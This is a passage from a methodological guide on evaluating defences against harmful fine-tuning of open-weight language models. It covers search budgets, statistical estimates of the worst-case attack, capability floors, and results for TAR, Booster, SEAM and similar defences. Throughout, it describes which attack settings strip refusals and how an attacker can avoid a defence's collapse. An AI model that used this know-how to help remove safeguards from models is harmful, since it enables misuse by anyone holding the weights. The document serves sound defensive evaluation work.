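|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 14% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 7% |

Five failures in a row are much weaker evidence than they look, since the attack could still work almost half the time.

These limits assume that all the runs come from the same distribution. In a sweep, the success rate usually differs between learning rates, and the limit then applies only to the average rate over the settings tested. For instance, if forty runs all fail, with five seeds at each of eight settings, the average success rate is probably below 7%. But one setting could have a rate of 45% and the other seven a rate of zero, for an average of under 6%. An attacker who found that one setting would need only a few tries.

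Adaptive searches, which many evaluators use, also break the assumption, because the software chooses each new trial's settings based on earlier scores. Hossain and colleagues describe the 40 trials in each of their searches as independent, but they chose the settings with Bayesian optimisation, which concentrates on regions where earlier trials scored well. This often finds a strong attack sooner than random search would. It can also settle on a mediocre region early and leave a better one untested, and if every early trial scores close to zero, the scores provide almost no information about where to search next. Either way, 40 failures in an adaptive search don't justify the 7% limit. An evaluator who wants a limit can fix the best settings from the search and rerun them with new seeds.

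### Runs as part of the attack budget

The attack budget should include every run, including failed ones. If an attack takes 1,000 steps and works one time in five, the attacker needs 5,000 steps on average, and 14,000 to be 95% sure of a success. An attack that always works in 3,000 steps would need fewer. An evaluator who reports only the length of the successful run makes the unreliable attack appear to need a third as many steps as the reliable one.

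A defence that only makes attacks unreliable gives weak protection when a run costs as little as the $7 attack on TAR, because an attacker can keep repeating the run. Once one person succeeds, they can upload the model for everyone else.

The number of runs also limits how well the evaluator's worst case predicts what an attacker could achieve. An attacker who samples as many runs as the evaluator, from the same range of settings, has a 50% chance of finding a stronger attack. With nine times as many runs, the chance is 90%. The attack may be only slightly stronger, but the evaluator can't tell in advance how much stronger it will be.

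### The expected best result

A harmfulness score found in three runs means something different from the same score found in 300. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to report this for language-processing models in general. The researcher runs a random search of $B$ trials and then estimates the best score that someone with only $n$ trials should expect. If $v_{(1)} \le v_{(2)} \le \dots \le v_{(B)}$ are the scores in ascending order, the estimate is

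$$\hat{E}_n = \sum_{j=1}^{B} v_{(j)} \left[ \left(\frac{j}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{j-1}{B}\right)^n \right]$$

Here $(j/B)^n$ is the chance that $n$ random draws from the observed scores are all at or below $v_{(j)}$. The bracket is therefore the chance that $v_{(j)}$ is the highest of the $n$ draws. The formula reuses the runs from the search, so it requires no extra training.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average whenever $n$ is above one and the scores vary. The formula treats the draws as if the same run could come up twice, so some sets of five draws miss the best of five runs. Their corrected estimate takes every possible group of $n$ different runs and averages the best score in each:

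$$\hat{U}_n = \sum_{j=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}} \, v_{(j)}$$

The next table applies both formulas to the five scores from earlier (0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.20 and 0.70).

| Trials, $n$ | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

With one trial, both estimates equal the mean. By five trials, the original estimate is well below the score the search found. Underestimating an attack makes the defence look better than it is, so evaluators should use the corrected formula.

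The ranking of two defences can depend on the number of trials. Suppose every attack on defence A ends at 0.40, while attacks on defence B end at 0.05 nine times out of ten and at 0.70 otherwise. B has the lower expected worst result if the attacker gets up to seven runs, and A does from eight runs onwards. Dodge and colleagues observed such a reversal with two text classifiers, where a simple model had the better expected score up to about ten trials and a neural network did after that.

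Neither formula can predict results for more than $B$ trials. The right-hand end of the curve is also unreliable: in the example, the value at five trials depends entirely on one run. Tang and colleagues tested a common way of computing error bars for these curves, which resamples the observed scores many times. In simulations with 50 trials, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by $n = 20$. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, warn that curves without error bars can give contradictory results when there are too few trials, and propose confidence bands instead.

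Both formulas need random, independent trials. To draw this curve for an adaptive search, the evaluator would have to repeat the whole search several times.

If a run leaves the model below the capability floor, the attacker won't use the resulting model. In the formula, the evaluator can give such a run the harmfulness of the released model, because the attacker can always use that model instead.

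### TamperBench's search

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, searches for the strongest attack on each model. They applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. The attacks included full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful data, the same two methods on harmless data, and several variants that combine harmful examples with jailbreak prompts.

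For eight of the nine attacks, they ran a 40-trial search on every model, for a total of 6,720 trials. The search varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, the number of steps from 16 to 1,024, the schedule, the chat format and, for LoRA, the size of the added matrices. For each model and attack, they kept the most harmful result that stayed within a limit on lost capability.

The strongest attack on each of the 21 models raised that model's StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The highest score from several hundred trials isn't comparable with a score from one run, but it is the right figure for a worst-case claim. The published version of TAR did best among the five defended models, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88, but its defence training had already greatly reduced its general ability.

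The kind of attack made little difference to the average score. One jailbreak variant was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, but it averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain full fine-tuning and 0.81 for plain LoRA. With gaps this small, chance may have decided some of the rankings. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues let the search choose among three optimisers instead of one and found no stronger attack in 70 trials. But increasing the harmful dataset from 64 to 3,000 examples raised the best scores from about 0.63 to 0.7.

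The ninth attack changes the model's numerical inputs, not its weights. It had relatively little effect on the larger models, but Hossain and colleagues ran it only at fixed settings because each run took seven or eight times as much compute as fine-tuning. The attack may be weaker, or a search might have found settings that made it more effective.

### Seven defences on three base models

Hossain and colleagues also built each of seven defences separately into three models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and ran the same search on the 21 resulting models. Four of the defences were Booster, SDD, T-Vaccine and TAR. The other three were CRL, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful prompts together, CTRL, which rewrites training data into more predictable text, and RSN-Tune, which retrains only the neurons most involved in refusing.

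None of the seven defences withstood the attacks while keeping the model useful. The summary score is the attacker's best result for each malicious attack, averaged over the attacks. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD scored within 0.04 of the undefended model on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. On the Llama models, CTRL and T-Vaccine cut accuracy on general questions from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

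The defences' developers might object to some of the implementations. Hossain and colleagues mostly used default settings, but raised SDD's learning rate fortyfold because they saw little effect at the published value, and trained CTRL for 5 epochs instead of 50 because the longer training ruined the model. CTRL's damage to the Llama models may have little to do with the method, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage. Hossain and colleagues couldn't get RSN-Tune to work even with its developers' code, so its result is very weak evidence of how a working version would perform.

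The attacker also had 40 trials per attack to adapt to each defended model, while the defences were not tuned for the model they protected. This setup is realistic if a developer applies a published method unchanged, but it doesn't show how well a carefully tuned defence could do.

### A weak attack and a full one

Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences, Booster and the one-step version of TAR. They first set up a weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, which was closer to what several of these defences were built to handle. They used a 40-trial search to find the strongest such attack on each undefended model. They then tried 30 settings for each defence against that fixed attack, kept the setting that gave the least harmfulness, and searched again for the best weak and full attacks on the resulting models.

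Under the weak attack, tuned Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The tuned TAR variant lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full attack, every configuration, tuned or untuned, scored 0.82 or above.

Hossain and colleagues searched for a new attack after fixing the defence, so their 0.07 is more convincing than if they had reported the attack used for tuning. It is also the best of the results they highlight.

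The full attack used both more steps and more harmful data, so it isn't clear which change made it so much stronger. At 16 examples per step, 64 steps cover 1,024 examples, of which about 20 are harmful. If the step limit overrode the listed setting of one pass through 1,350 examples, the longest full attack covers 16,384 examples, all harmful. That is 16 times as many steps and about 800 times as many harmful examples. Booster might fail against more steps, more harmful data or only the combination.

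Two more attacks would settle this, one with 64 steps of purely harmful data and one with up to 1,024 steps of 2% harmful data. The full search included runs of 16 and 64 steps on purely harmful data, so its records may already contain part of the answer. If any of those runs broke tuned Booster, extra steps weren't necessary.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The best attack score can rise but never fall with more trials, so the defended model and the undefended control need the same number of trials over the same range of settings. Each model also needs its own search, because a defence can change which learning rate works best for the attack.

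Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method wins despite a smaller search, a larger one wouldn't change the result, but if it wins with a larger search, the extra trials may be the reason. Here, the model that ends up more harmful counts as the winner. A developer who wants to show that a defence helps can therefore safely use fewer runs on the control, since a weak search there only shrinks the apparent benefit. A critic who wants to show that the defence adds nothing can't do this, because the weak search could hide a real benefit.

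The evaluator should fix the defence's settings before the final attack. A developer who tries 30 versions against the final attack and reports the best one has partly selected for luck and for resistance to that particular attack. The developer can tune against other attacks, as long as they report how many versions they tried.

Training a defended model also involves random choices. To evaluate one released model, the evaluator only needs to vary the attack's seeds, since every attacker starts from the same weights. To support a claim about the defence method in general, the evaluator needs several defended models, each trained with a different seed.

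### Scoring the winning run again

Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how harmful the attacked model is. If 40 attacked models all have a true harmfulness of 0.30, and scoring adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest measured score will be about 0.34. An error of that size doesn't matter much for a result like TamperBench's 0.74, but it could push a borderline model over a threshold.

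The solution is to select the run with one set of prompts and report its score on another. Hossain and colleagues don't describe doing this, or repeating the winning runs with new seeds. Scoring the same weights on new prompts shows whether that model is really harmful, which is what matters for a worst-case claim. Training again with new seeds shows how reliable the attack is, and so how many runs an attacker should expect to need. Even if the repeats fail, an attacker could still use the first model.

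A search that maximises an automatic judge's score will also tend to find any models whose answers the judge wrongly marks as unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026), some models fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions answered safety questions with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Testing such models on new prompts won't catch the problem, because the judge will make the same mistake again, so the evaluator should also use a second judge and read some of the answers.

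After a LoRA attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues read its replies to a sample of ten harmful prompts. The model replied directly to all ten, though the researchers didn't count a direct reply as necessarily harmful.

### Dividing a limited number of runs

When there are too few runs for a thorough search, the evaluator has to balance trying more settings against repeating runs. One reasonable split of 40 runs on the defended model is to use half to look for promising settings and most of the rest for repeats.

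| Purpose | Runs | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Broad search | 20 | Five learning rates, two schedules and two lengths, one run each |
| Closer search | 5 | Learning rates beside or between the best ones |
| Repeats | 15 | The three most promising settings, five new seeds each |

Every run should have a different seed, including those in the broad search. If all the runs share a seed that happens to put the examples in an order the defence resists, the whole sweep will fail for the same reason.

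When no run in the broad search succeeds, the most promising settings are the ones that raised harmfulness most, even if only slightly. If harmfulness didn't change, the evaluator can choose the runs in which the model learned the harmful training examples best without being damaged.

Five repeats have a 67% chance of catching an attack that works one time in five. Putting all fifteen repeats on one setting would raise that to 96% but leave the other two settings with a single run each. Splitting the repeats across three settings seems better when their results are close, and concentrating them on one seems better when it clearly stands out. If the ten shorter attacks in the broad search are each an eighth as long as the longer ones, together they use little more compute than one long run, so an evaluator who is short of compute rather than time can add more short runs without using much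 more of it.

Once a run succeeds and the evaluator has confirmed the result on new prompts, more runs at that budget can't change the conclusion that the defence fails in the worst case. The remaining runs are more useful at smaller budgets, where the evaluator can find out how little training the attack needs.

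## Measuring capability alongside harmfulness

An evaluator who keeps the run with the highest harmfulness score may select a model that the attack has made useless. To prevent this, the evaluator also scores every checkpoint for capability and ignores those below a floor, the lowest capability score at which an attacked model still counts as useful to the attacker.

### False successes and false failures

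If the learning rate is too high, each update overshoots and damages what the model has learned. Refusal is learned too, so the damaged model may stop refusing harmful requests but also lose much of the knowledge that would make its answers useful. An evaluator who measures only harmfulness will wrongly count this as a successful attack.

The StrongREJECT judge gives gibberish a score near zero, but a wrong answer can still score well if it is specific and convincing. When Hossain and colleagues selected the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro had fallen from 59% to 18%. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question, so guessing earns about 10%.

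Knowledge tests can produce the opposite error, a false failure, because a broken model picks answers roughly at random and scores about 25% on WMDP, the same score that a knowledge-removing defence is meant to produce. Qi and colleagues suspected that some attacks on TAR had failed in this way, since a gentler schedule recovered the knowledge. Measuring general knowledge on the failed checkpoints would test that suspicion. If general accuracy had also dropped to chance, the run broke the model; otherwise, the model still worked but couldn't answer the dangerous questions.

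| Harmfulness or restricted knowledge | Capability | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Kept | The attack succeeded |
| High | Lost | False success |
| Low | Kept | The defence held, or the attack was too weak |
| Low | Lost | The run broke the model, and a gentler one might succeed |

In the last case, the evaluator should check the undefended control after the same attack. If the control is also ruined, the learning rate was too high. If the control still works, the defence has made the model fragile, and the evaluator needs to test whether gentler settings avoid the damage.

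Capability and harmfulness scores cannot replace each other. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues found a rank correlation of only −0.39 between the change in MMLU-Pro accuracy and the change in harmfulness.

### Setting the floor and testing its influence

TamperBench allows an attacked model to lose at most 10% of the MMLU-Pro accuracy it had before the attack. The limit is relative, so a model that starts at 0.45 may fall to 0.405.

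The 10% figure is a convention. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may not always need to preserve capability. Writing abusive messages, for example, takes much less capability than planning a chemical synthesis. A less arbitrary floor would be the score of the best undefended model that the attacker could get just as easily, because below that score the attacker would do better to use that model instead.

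Evaluators can test how much the floor affects the results without any more training, by selecting again from the same runs at several limits. A looser limit can never lower the highest harmfulness score, so the useful measure is how much the score rises. When Hossain and colleagues loosened the limit to 20%, harmfulness rose further, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The Qwen3-8B result above comes from removing the limit. If a model's score barely changes between 10% and 20%, the choice of floor isn't important, but if it rises sharply, the evaluator should report both results.

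Their search maximised harmfulness alone, and they applied the floor afterwards. Some of the 40 trials for each attack may therefore have gone into refining attacks that the floor then ruled out, so the reported scores could underestimate the strongest attack above the floor. Giving a low score to any trial that falls below the floor would direct the search towards models that remain useful.

A percentage drop also means different things on different tests, because some of every multiple-choice score comes from guessing. The share of real ability that survives an attack is roughly

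$$r = \frac{s - g}{s_0 - g}$$

where $s$ is the score after the attack, $s_0$ the score before it and $g$ the score from guessing. On a four-option test, a fall from 0.50 to 0.45 is a 10% drop but removes a fifth of the ability above guessing. By this measure, Qwen3-8B kept about 16% of its ability.

Hossain and colleagues used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save computing time. At an accuracy of 0.45, a sample of that size gives a standard error of about 0.02, nearly half the permitted drop of 0.045. Some trials' measured accuracy will fall on the wrong side of the permitted minimum by chance, so the evaluator should score the selected model again on more questions.

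### How well one test represents the others

MMLU-Pro can't measure everything an attacker might want, so Hossain and colleagues checked it against other tests on the same 48 combinations. MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10% in 28 of them. In 79% to 89% of those cases, scores also fell by at least 10% on tests of instruction following (IFEval), conversation (MT-Bench), mathematics (Minerva-Math) and one kind of programming (LiveBench-Coding).

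Scores on WMDP and on MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, tended to move in the same direction as MMLU-Pro scores, but by less. Scores on LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills such as designing protocols, showed no correlation with MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro may therefore be a poor guide to the skills relevant to biological weapons, although models this small may do too badly on LAB-Bench for any damage to show.

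The check is good evidence that a model that fails the floor has lost ability in general. It is weaker evidence that a model that passes has kept its other abilities, which is what the floor assumes. Testing that assumption would require counting how often the other scores fell in the 20 cases where the MMLU-Pro score held up. Until someone does this, it is safer to score the winning run on two or three different tests, including one close to the misuse in question.

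### Capability lost before the attack

A defence can reduce a model's capability before anyone attacks it. The released TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Part of the gap comes from formatting, because the TAR model gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the answers instead, the score rose only to 0.24, so most of the gap reflects lost capability. The loss was smaller on the easier, four-option MMLU, where TAR's developers had reported a fall from 67.3% to 54.7%.

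This makes the reference point for the floor important.

| Model | Score before the attack | Floor relative to that model | Floor relative to the undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| TAR | 0.18 | 0.162 | 0.405 |

TamperBench sets its capability floor relative to the defended model's score, which is lenient to attacks on TAR. An attacked TAR model can pass with a score of 0.17, but an undefended model with that score would fail by a wide margin. Few attackers would want such a model when they could fine-tune the ordinary Llama.

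A floor relative to the undefended model has the opposite problem. TAR is already below the 0.405 floor before the attack begins, so an attack can't count as a success unless it also restores lost ability. A developer could therefore make a defence pass this test by damaging the model's abilities enough before release.

The first floor shows whether the attack did further damage, and the second shows whether the attacker ended up with anything close to the original model. An evaluator should apply both, and separately report the capability lost before the attack as damage done by the defence. The second floor has to allow for recovery, because fine-tuning can also repair such damage, as Zloczower and colleagues saw with Vaccine on Llama-2.

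In extreme cases, a floor set relative to the defended model's score has no effect. CTRL and T-Vaccine left the two Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of 0.07 to 0.09. Allowing a 10% drop puts the floor at about 0.06 to 0.08, which a model that guesses at random would pass. Scores below chance also suggest that the models weren't properly answering the questions. The CTRL model kept repeating an answer from one of the worked examples in the prompt, and the T-Vaccine model refused harmless questions when the examples were left out.

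A model whose capabilities were damaged before the attack can also look resistant, because its harmful answers are less useful. StrongREJECT helps distinguish weakness from refusal because it grades refusal separately from answer quality. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 for harmfulness and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. They refused almost equally often (12% and 10%), but the smaller model gave worse answers. TAR refused 38% of the time after the same kinds of attack, compared with 10% for the undefended model, so at least part of its lower harmfulness came from refusals.

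### Defences designed to collapse

For a self-destruction defence, a low capability score after an attack counts in the defence's favour, provided that the attacker can't avoid the collapse.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tested SEAM, a defence of this kind. They trained each model for 500 steps to minimise

$$L_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha L_{\text{refuse}} + \beta \cos(g_{\text{harm}}, g_{\text{benign}})$$

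The first term makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, and the second trains it to refuse. In the third, $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{benign}}$ are the gradients of the loss on harmful and harmless examples. Their cosine is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are exactly opposed. For a small step of gradient descent on harmful data, the loss on harmless data changes by about

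$$-\eta \, \|g_{\text{harm}}\| \, \|g_{\text{benign}}\| \cos(g_{\text{harm}}, g_{\text{benign}})$$

which is a rise when the cosine is negative. When Wang and colleagues left the third term out, attacks barely affected capability, which confirms that this term causes the collapse.

The attack fine-tuned a Llama-2 7B chat model on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, using 20 seeds at each of five peak learning rates. Harmfulness is the average output of a classifier, on a scale of 0 to 100. Capability is the average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions, where guessing earns roughly 25%. Before the attack, the undefended model and the one defended with SEAM both had a harmfulness of 5.0. The undefended model scored 51.6 for capability and the defended one 50.8, so SEAM barely reduced capability on this model.

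| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the three lower learning rates, SEAM resisted the attack but lost some capability. At the two highest, it collapsed and its answers became strings of punctuation and short, disconnected words. Measured only by harmfulness, those two rows would look like perfect resistance. The undefended model's capability score stayed near 50 at every rate, which shows that SEAM caused the collapse, not the learning rate alone.

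No successful seed was lost in the averaging. At 8 × 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation of harmfulness across the 20 runs was 1.2, so no single run can have scored above about 11.

Results on other models were less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues call a model compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its capability is above 30. By that rule, attacks compromised SEAM on Llama3-8b at 5 × 10⁻⁵ (harmfulness 12.6, capability 35.5) and on Llama3-3b at 10⁻⁴ (17.5 and 40.4). Neither result would count under TamperBench's 10% limit, because both models had lost more than a fifth of their capability. SEAM still greatly reduced harmfulness, which reached about 77 or 78 in undefended versions at the same rates. On Qwen2.5-3b at 10⁻⁴, the SEAM model's harmfulness was 52.5, but its capability was 25.7, so the attack was almost certainly a false success.

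SEAM's cost before the attack also varied. It lowered the capability of Llama3-8b from 61.5 to 55.2, a loss of about 10%.

### Whether an attacker can avoid the collapse

Wang and colleagues also ran much longer attacks at lower learning rates to see whether this would avoid a collapse. Slower training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. At 10⁻⁶, capability was 45.5 after 2,500 steps and 39.2 after 12,500, and the model had collapsed by 50,000. The learning rate summed over all steps explains these results well. If all the attacks used the same schedule shape, three attacks at rates from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ had the same sum and ended with similar capability (39.2, 40.5 and 42.7). Every attack with at least twice that sum collapsed.

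The slower attacks did reach higher harmfulness before that point. At the same summed learning rate, harmfulness was 9.7 and 9.9 in the two slow attacks and 3.1 in the fast one. Harmfulness may have peaked between 12,500 and 50,000 steps, but an evaluator would need checkpoints in that range to find out.

The design doesn't guarantee a collapse, because some small change to the model's weights lowers both losses unless the two gradients are exactly opposed. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding harmless examples to the attack's training objective. As they increased the weight on those examples from 0 to 0.2, harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and capability from 42.7 to 44.6. Both were highest at the largest weight tested, so the experiment fails the edge check.

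In another test, the researchers mixed harmful examples into a harmless dataset. With 20% harmful data, the model defended by SEAM kept all its capability and had a harmfulness score of 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. The attack did not trigger the collapse, so the protection came from SEAM's resistance to harmful training. The researchers tested no proportions between 20% and 100% harmful data, and used only one learning rate.

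Collapse also doesn't protect against attacks that involve no harmful training. Editing the weights to suppress refusals, a known attack, succeeded 98% of the time on SEAM and 99% on the undefended model. Combining SEAM with a second defence that trains the model to give longer and more varied refusals cut the attack's success rate to 36%.

The strongest test of a self-destruction defence is a search for the most harmful model above the capability floor. TamperBench ran this kind of search on SDD. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned SDD models on 50 or 100 examples, the models lost capability, roughly as SDD's developers intended. But the full search made two SDD models almost as harmful as their undefended controls while keeping them above the capability floor. Neither TamperBench nor the 72-run experiment included SEAM. A comparable search on SEAM would vary the learning rate, number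 of steps and share of harmless data together, and would score checkpoints throughout training, since an attacker can stop just before the model collapses.

The evaluator would have to repeat the search for each defended model, because the collapse depends on how the developer tuned the defence. When Wang and colleagues cut $\beta$ to a hundredth of its usual value, an attack at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ left the model with a harmfulness of 67.5 and a capability of 47.3.

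### Whether an attacker can repair the model

Wang and colleagues also tried to restore a collapsed Llama-2 model. They trained it for 50 passes through 10,000 examples that were all harmless, all harmful or an even mixture of the two. Capability started at 24.5 and never rose above 25.8. They conclude that full repair might take as many resources as training a new model, but they tried only one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, on one collapsed model. A failed repair needs the same checks as a failed attack, including tests across a range of learning rates and schedules.

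Whether an attacker can repair a collapsed model matters less than whether they can avoid the collapse, because they still have the released weights and can start again with different settings.

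## Plotting the curve

Most readers of an evaluation will see a figure rather than the hundreds of scores behind it. The same scores can make a defence look strong or nearly useless, depending on which runs the evaluator plots and how they draw the axes.

### An invented example

Every number in this table is invented. An evaluator attacks a defended model and its undefended control once at each of three learning rates, and scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 at six checkpoints. A dagger (†) marks a checkpoint below the capability floor.

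| Model and learning rate | 10 steps | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended, 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Defended, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Defended, 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.50† | 0.52† |
| Undefended, 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Undefended, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
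| Undefended, 10⁻⁴ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The learning rate stays constant during each run, so the checkpoint at step 100 is also the model that a 100-step attack would produce.

Suppose the threshold is 0.4, and a score of exactly 0.4 counts as crossing it. The defended model crosses at 300 steps with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and at 1,000 steps with 3 × 10⁻⁵, but it stays under the threshold for all 3,000 steps with 10⁻⁵. An evaluator who tested only 10⁻⁵ could truthfully report that last result, even though an attacker has no reason to use that rate. Adding the control at the same rate would make the defence look even better, because the control crosses at 300 steps.

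The worst-case curve combines the three runs. At each budget, the evaluator takes the highest harmfulness of any checkpoint within that budget, leaving out checkpoints below the capability floor.

| Budget (steps) | Defended | Where the defended score comes from | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | Any of the three runs | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.48 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.52 |
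| 1,000 | 0.48 | 10⁻⁴, checkpoint at step 300 | 0.52 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 |

In the row for 1,000 steps, the fastest run scores 0.50 but has fallen below the floor, and the next best model scores 0.45. An attacker would do better to keep the fastest run's checkpoint from step 300, which scores 0.48, so the curve stays at 0.48.

The break points are 300 steps for the defended model and 30 for the control. The defence therefore makes the attack take ten times as many steps, but by 3,000 steps the defended model is almost as harmful as the control (0.50 against 0.53).

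Each budget is the length of a single run. An attacker who didn't know the best rate and tried all three would need three times as many steps on either model. The break points would become 900 and 90 steps, still a tenfold delay.

### Why the worst-case curve cannot fall

Let $h(c)$ be the harmfulness of checkpoint $c$, $k(c)$ its capability and $s(c)$ the number of steps it took to reach. With a capability floor of $k_{\min}$, the worst-case curve at budget $b$ is

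$$W(b) = \max\{\, h(c) : s(c) \le b,\; k(c) \ge k_{\min} \,\}$$

A bigger budget adds checkpoints to this set and removes none, so the maximum can't fall. In practice, an attacker who trains for too long still has the earlier checkpoints on disk. The released model counts as a checkpoint at zero steps.

The score in a single run can fall during training. In the 72-run experiment, one defended Qwen3 model peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) tracked eleven open-weight models through 500 steps of attack and also saw temporary reversals. Some of those reversals may be noise, since each test used only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

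Noise affects the worst-case curve too. The curve may dip slightly once the evaluator has rescored the winning checkpoints on fresh prompts, but a large dip means the evaluator has made a mistake.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) plots a similar curve for attacks on image classifiers, showing the best result so far against the number of iterations. It compares a standard attack at seven fixed step sizes with APGD, which adjusts its step size to the number of iterations available. The researchers ran APGD separately at six budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. With a bigger budget, APGD progressed more slowly at first but ended with a better result, so the early part of the longest run would have understated what a short attack could do. Checkpoints of a long fine-tuning run have the same problem unless the learning rate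 is constant, so a worst-case curve should usually include finished short runs too.

### The budget axis

On a linear axis from 0 to 3,000 steps, 15 centimetres wide, the two break points in the example would be 1.5 and 15 millimetres from the left edge. Both curves would look almost vertical at the start of the plot, and a reader could easily miss the delay. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a tenfold delay has the same width wherever it occurs. If the axis starts at 10 steps, the break points are about 3 and 9 centimetres from the left edge.

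A log axis can also mislead. The tenfold delay takes up 40% of the plot's width but is only 270 steps, which would cost about $2 at the earlier estimate of $7 for a 1,000-step attack on TAR. The slowest defended run gains about 0.01 in harmfulness per 100 steps from step 300 to the end, which is almost a straight line on a linear axis. On a log axis, the last segment is more than three times as steep as the one before it, which can make the defence appear to fail suddenly.

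A log axis is still the better default, because the interesting budgets range from tens of steps to thousands. The evaluator can give the extra steps or dollars in the caption. Since a log axis has no zero, the released model's score needs its own mark at the left edge. Zloczower and colleagues avoided this by plotting their first checkpoint, which is the same as the released model.

The number of steps plotted matters just as much. If the example had ended at 100 steps, the worst-case scores would have been 0.30 and 0.50, and the defence would have seemed to work. Dahlgren and Muhamed end their curves at 500 steps and use a single learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Hossain and colleagues cite outside tests in which the best defences lasted several hundred steps, so a plot that ends at 500 could stop just before a good defence fails.

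The axis should continue at least until the control has levelled off. If the defended model is still under the threshold at the end, it helps to extend the axis to the assumed attacker's budget and leave the untested part blank, so that readers can see how much the test left out. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models for 10,000 steps, while 1% of the original training would have been about 180,000 steps. On a log axis from 10 to 180,000 steps, nearly a third of the plot would be empty.

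### The harmfulness axis

A shortened vertical axis exaggerates small differences. The final gap between 0.50 and 0.53 fills 30% of the height of an axis from 0.45 to 0.55, but only 3% of one from 0 to 1. If a score can be zero, its axis should start at zero. The axis doesn't have to go up to 1, because even the undefended control may never get close, but every panel that a reader might compare should have the same range. Zloczower and colleagues use the same ranges in their figures for all four models.

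On multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, a model that guesses still scores about 25%, so an axis starting near 20% is reasonable if the plot includes a line for guessing. Qi and colleagues start their axis at 20% and mark three reference values for TAR: the defended model's accuracy before the attack, the original Llama model's accuracy, and the result that the TAR paper reported for the same attack. The last value is especially useful in a retest because readers can see whether the earlier result falls within the new range.

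### The missing control

Without the control, the invented figure would show harmfulness rising from 0.02 to 0.50, but not that the defence delays the attack tenfold.

An undefended version of a different model is a poor baseline. The three defended models in *TamperTest* are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, but Dahlgren and Muhamed compare them with an undefended Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Any difference between the curves could come from the defence or from the change of model, so small differences are not evidence about the defence.

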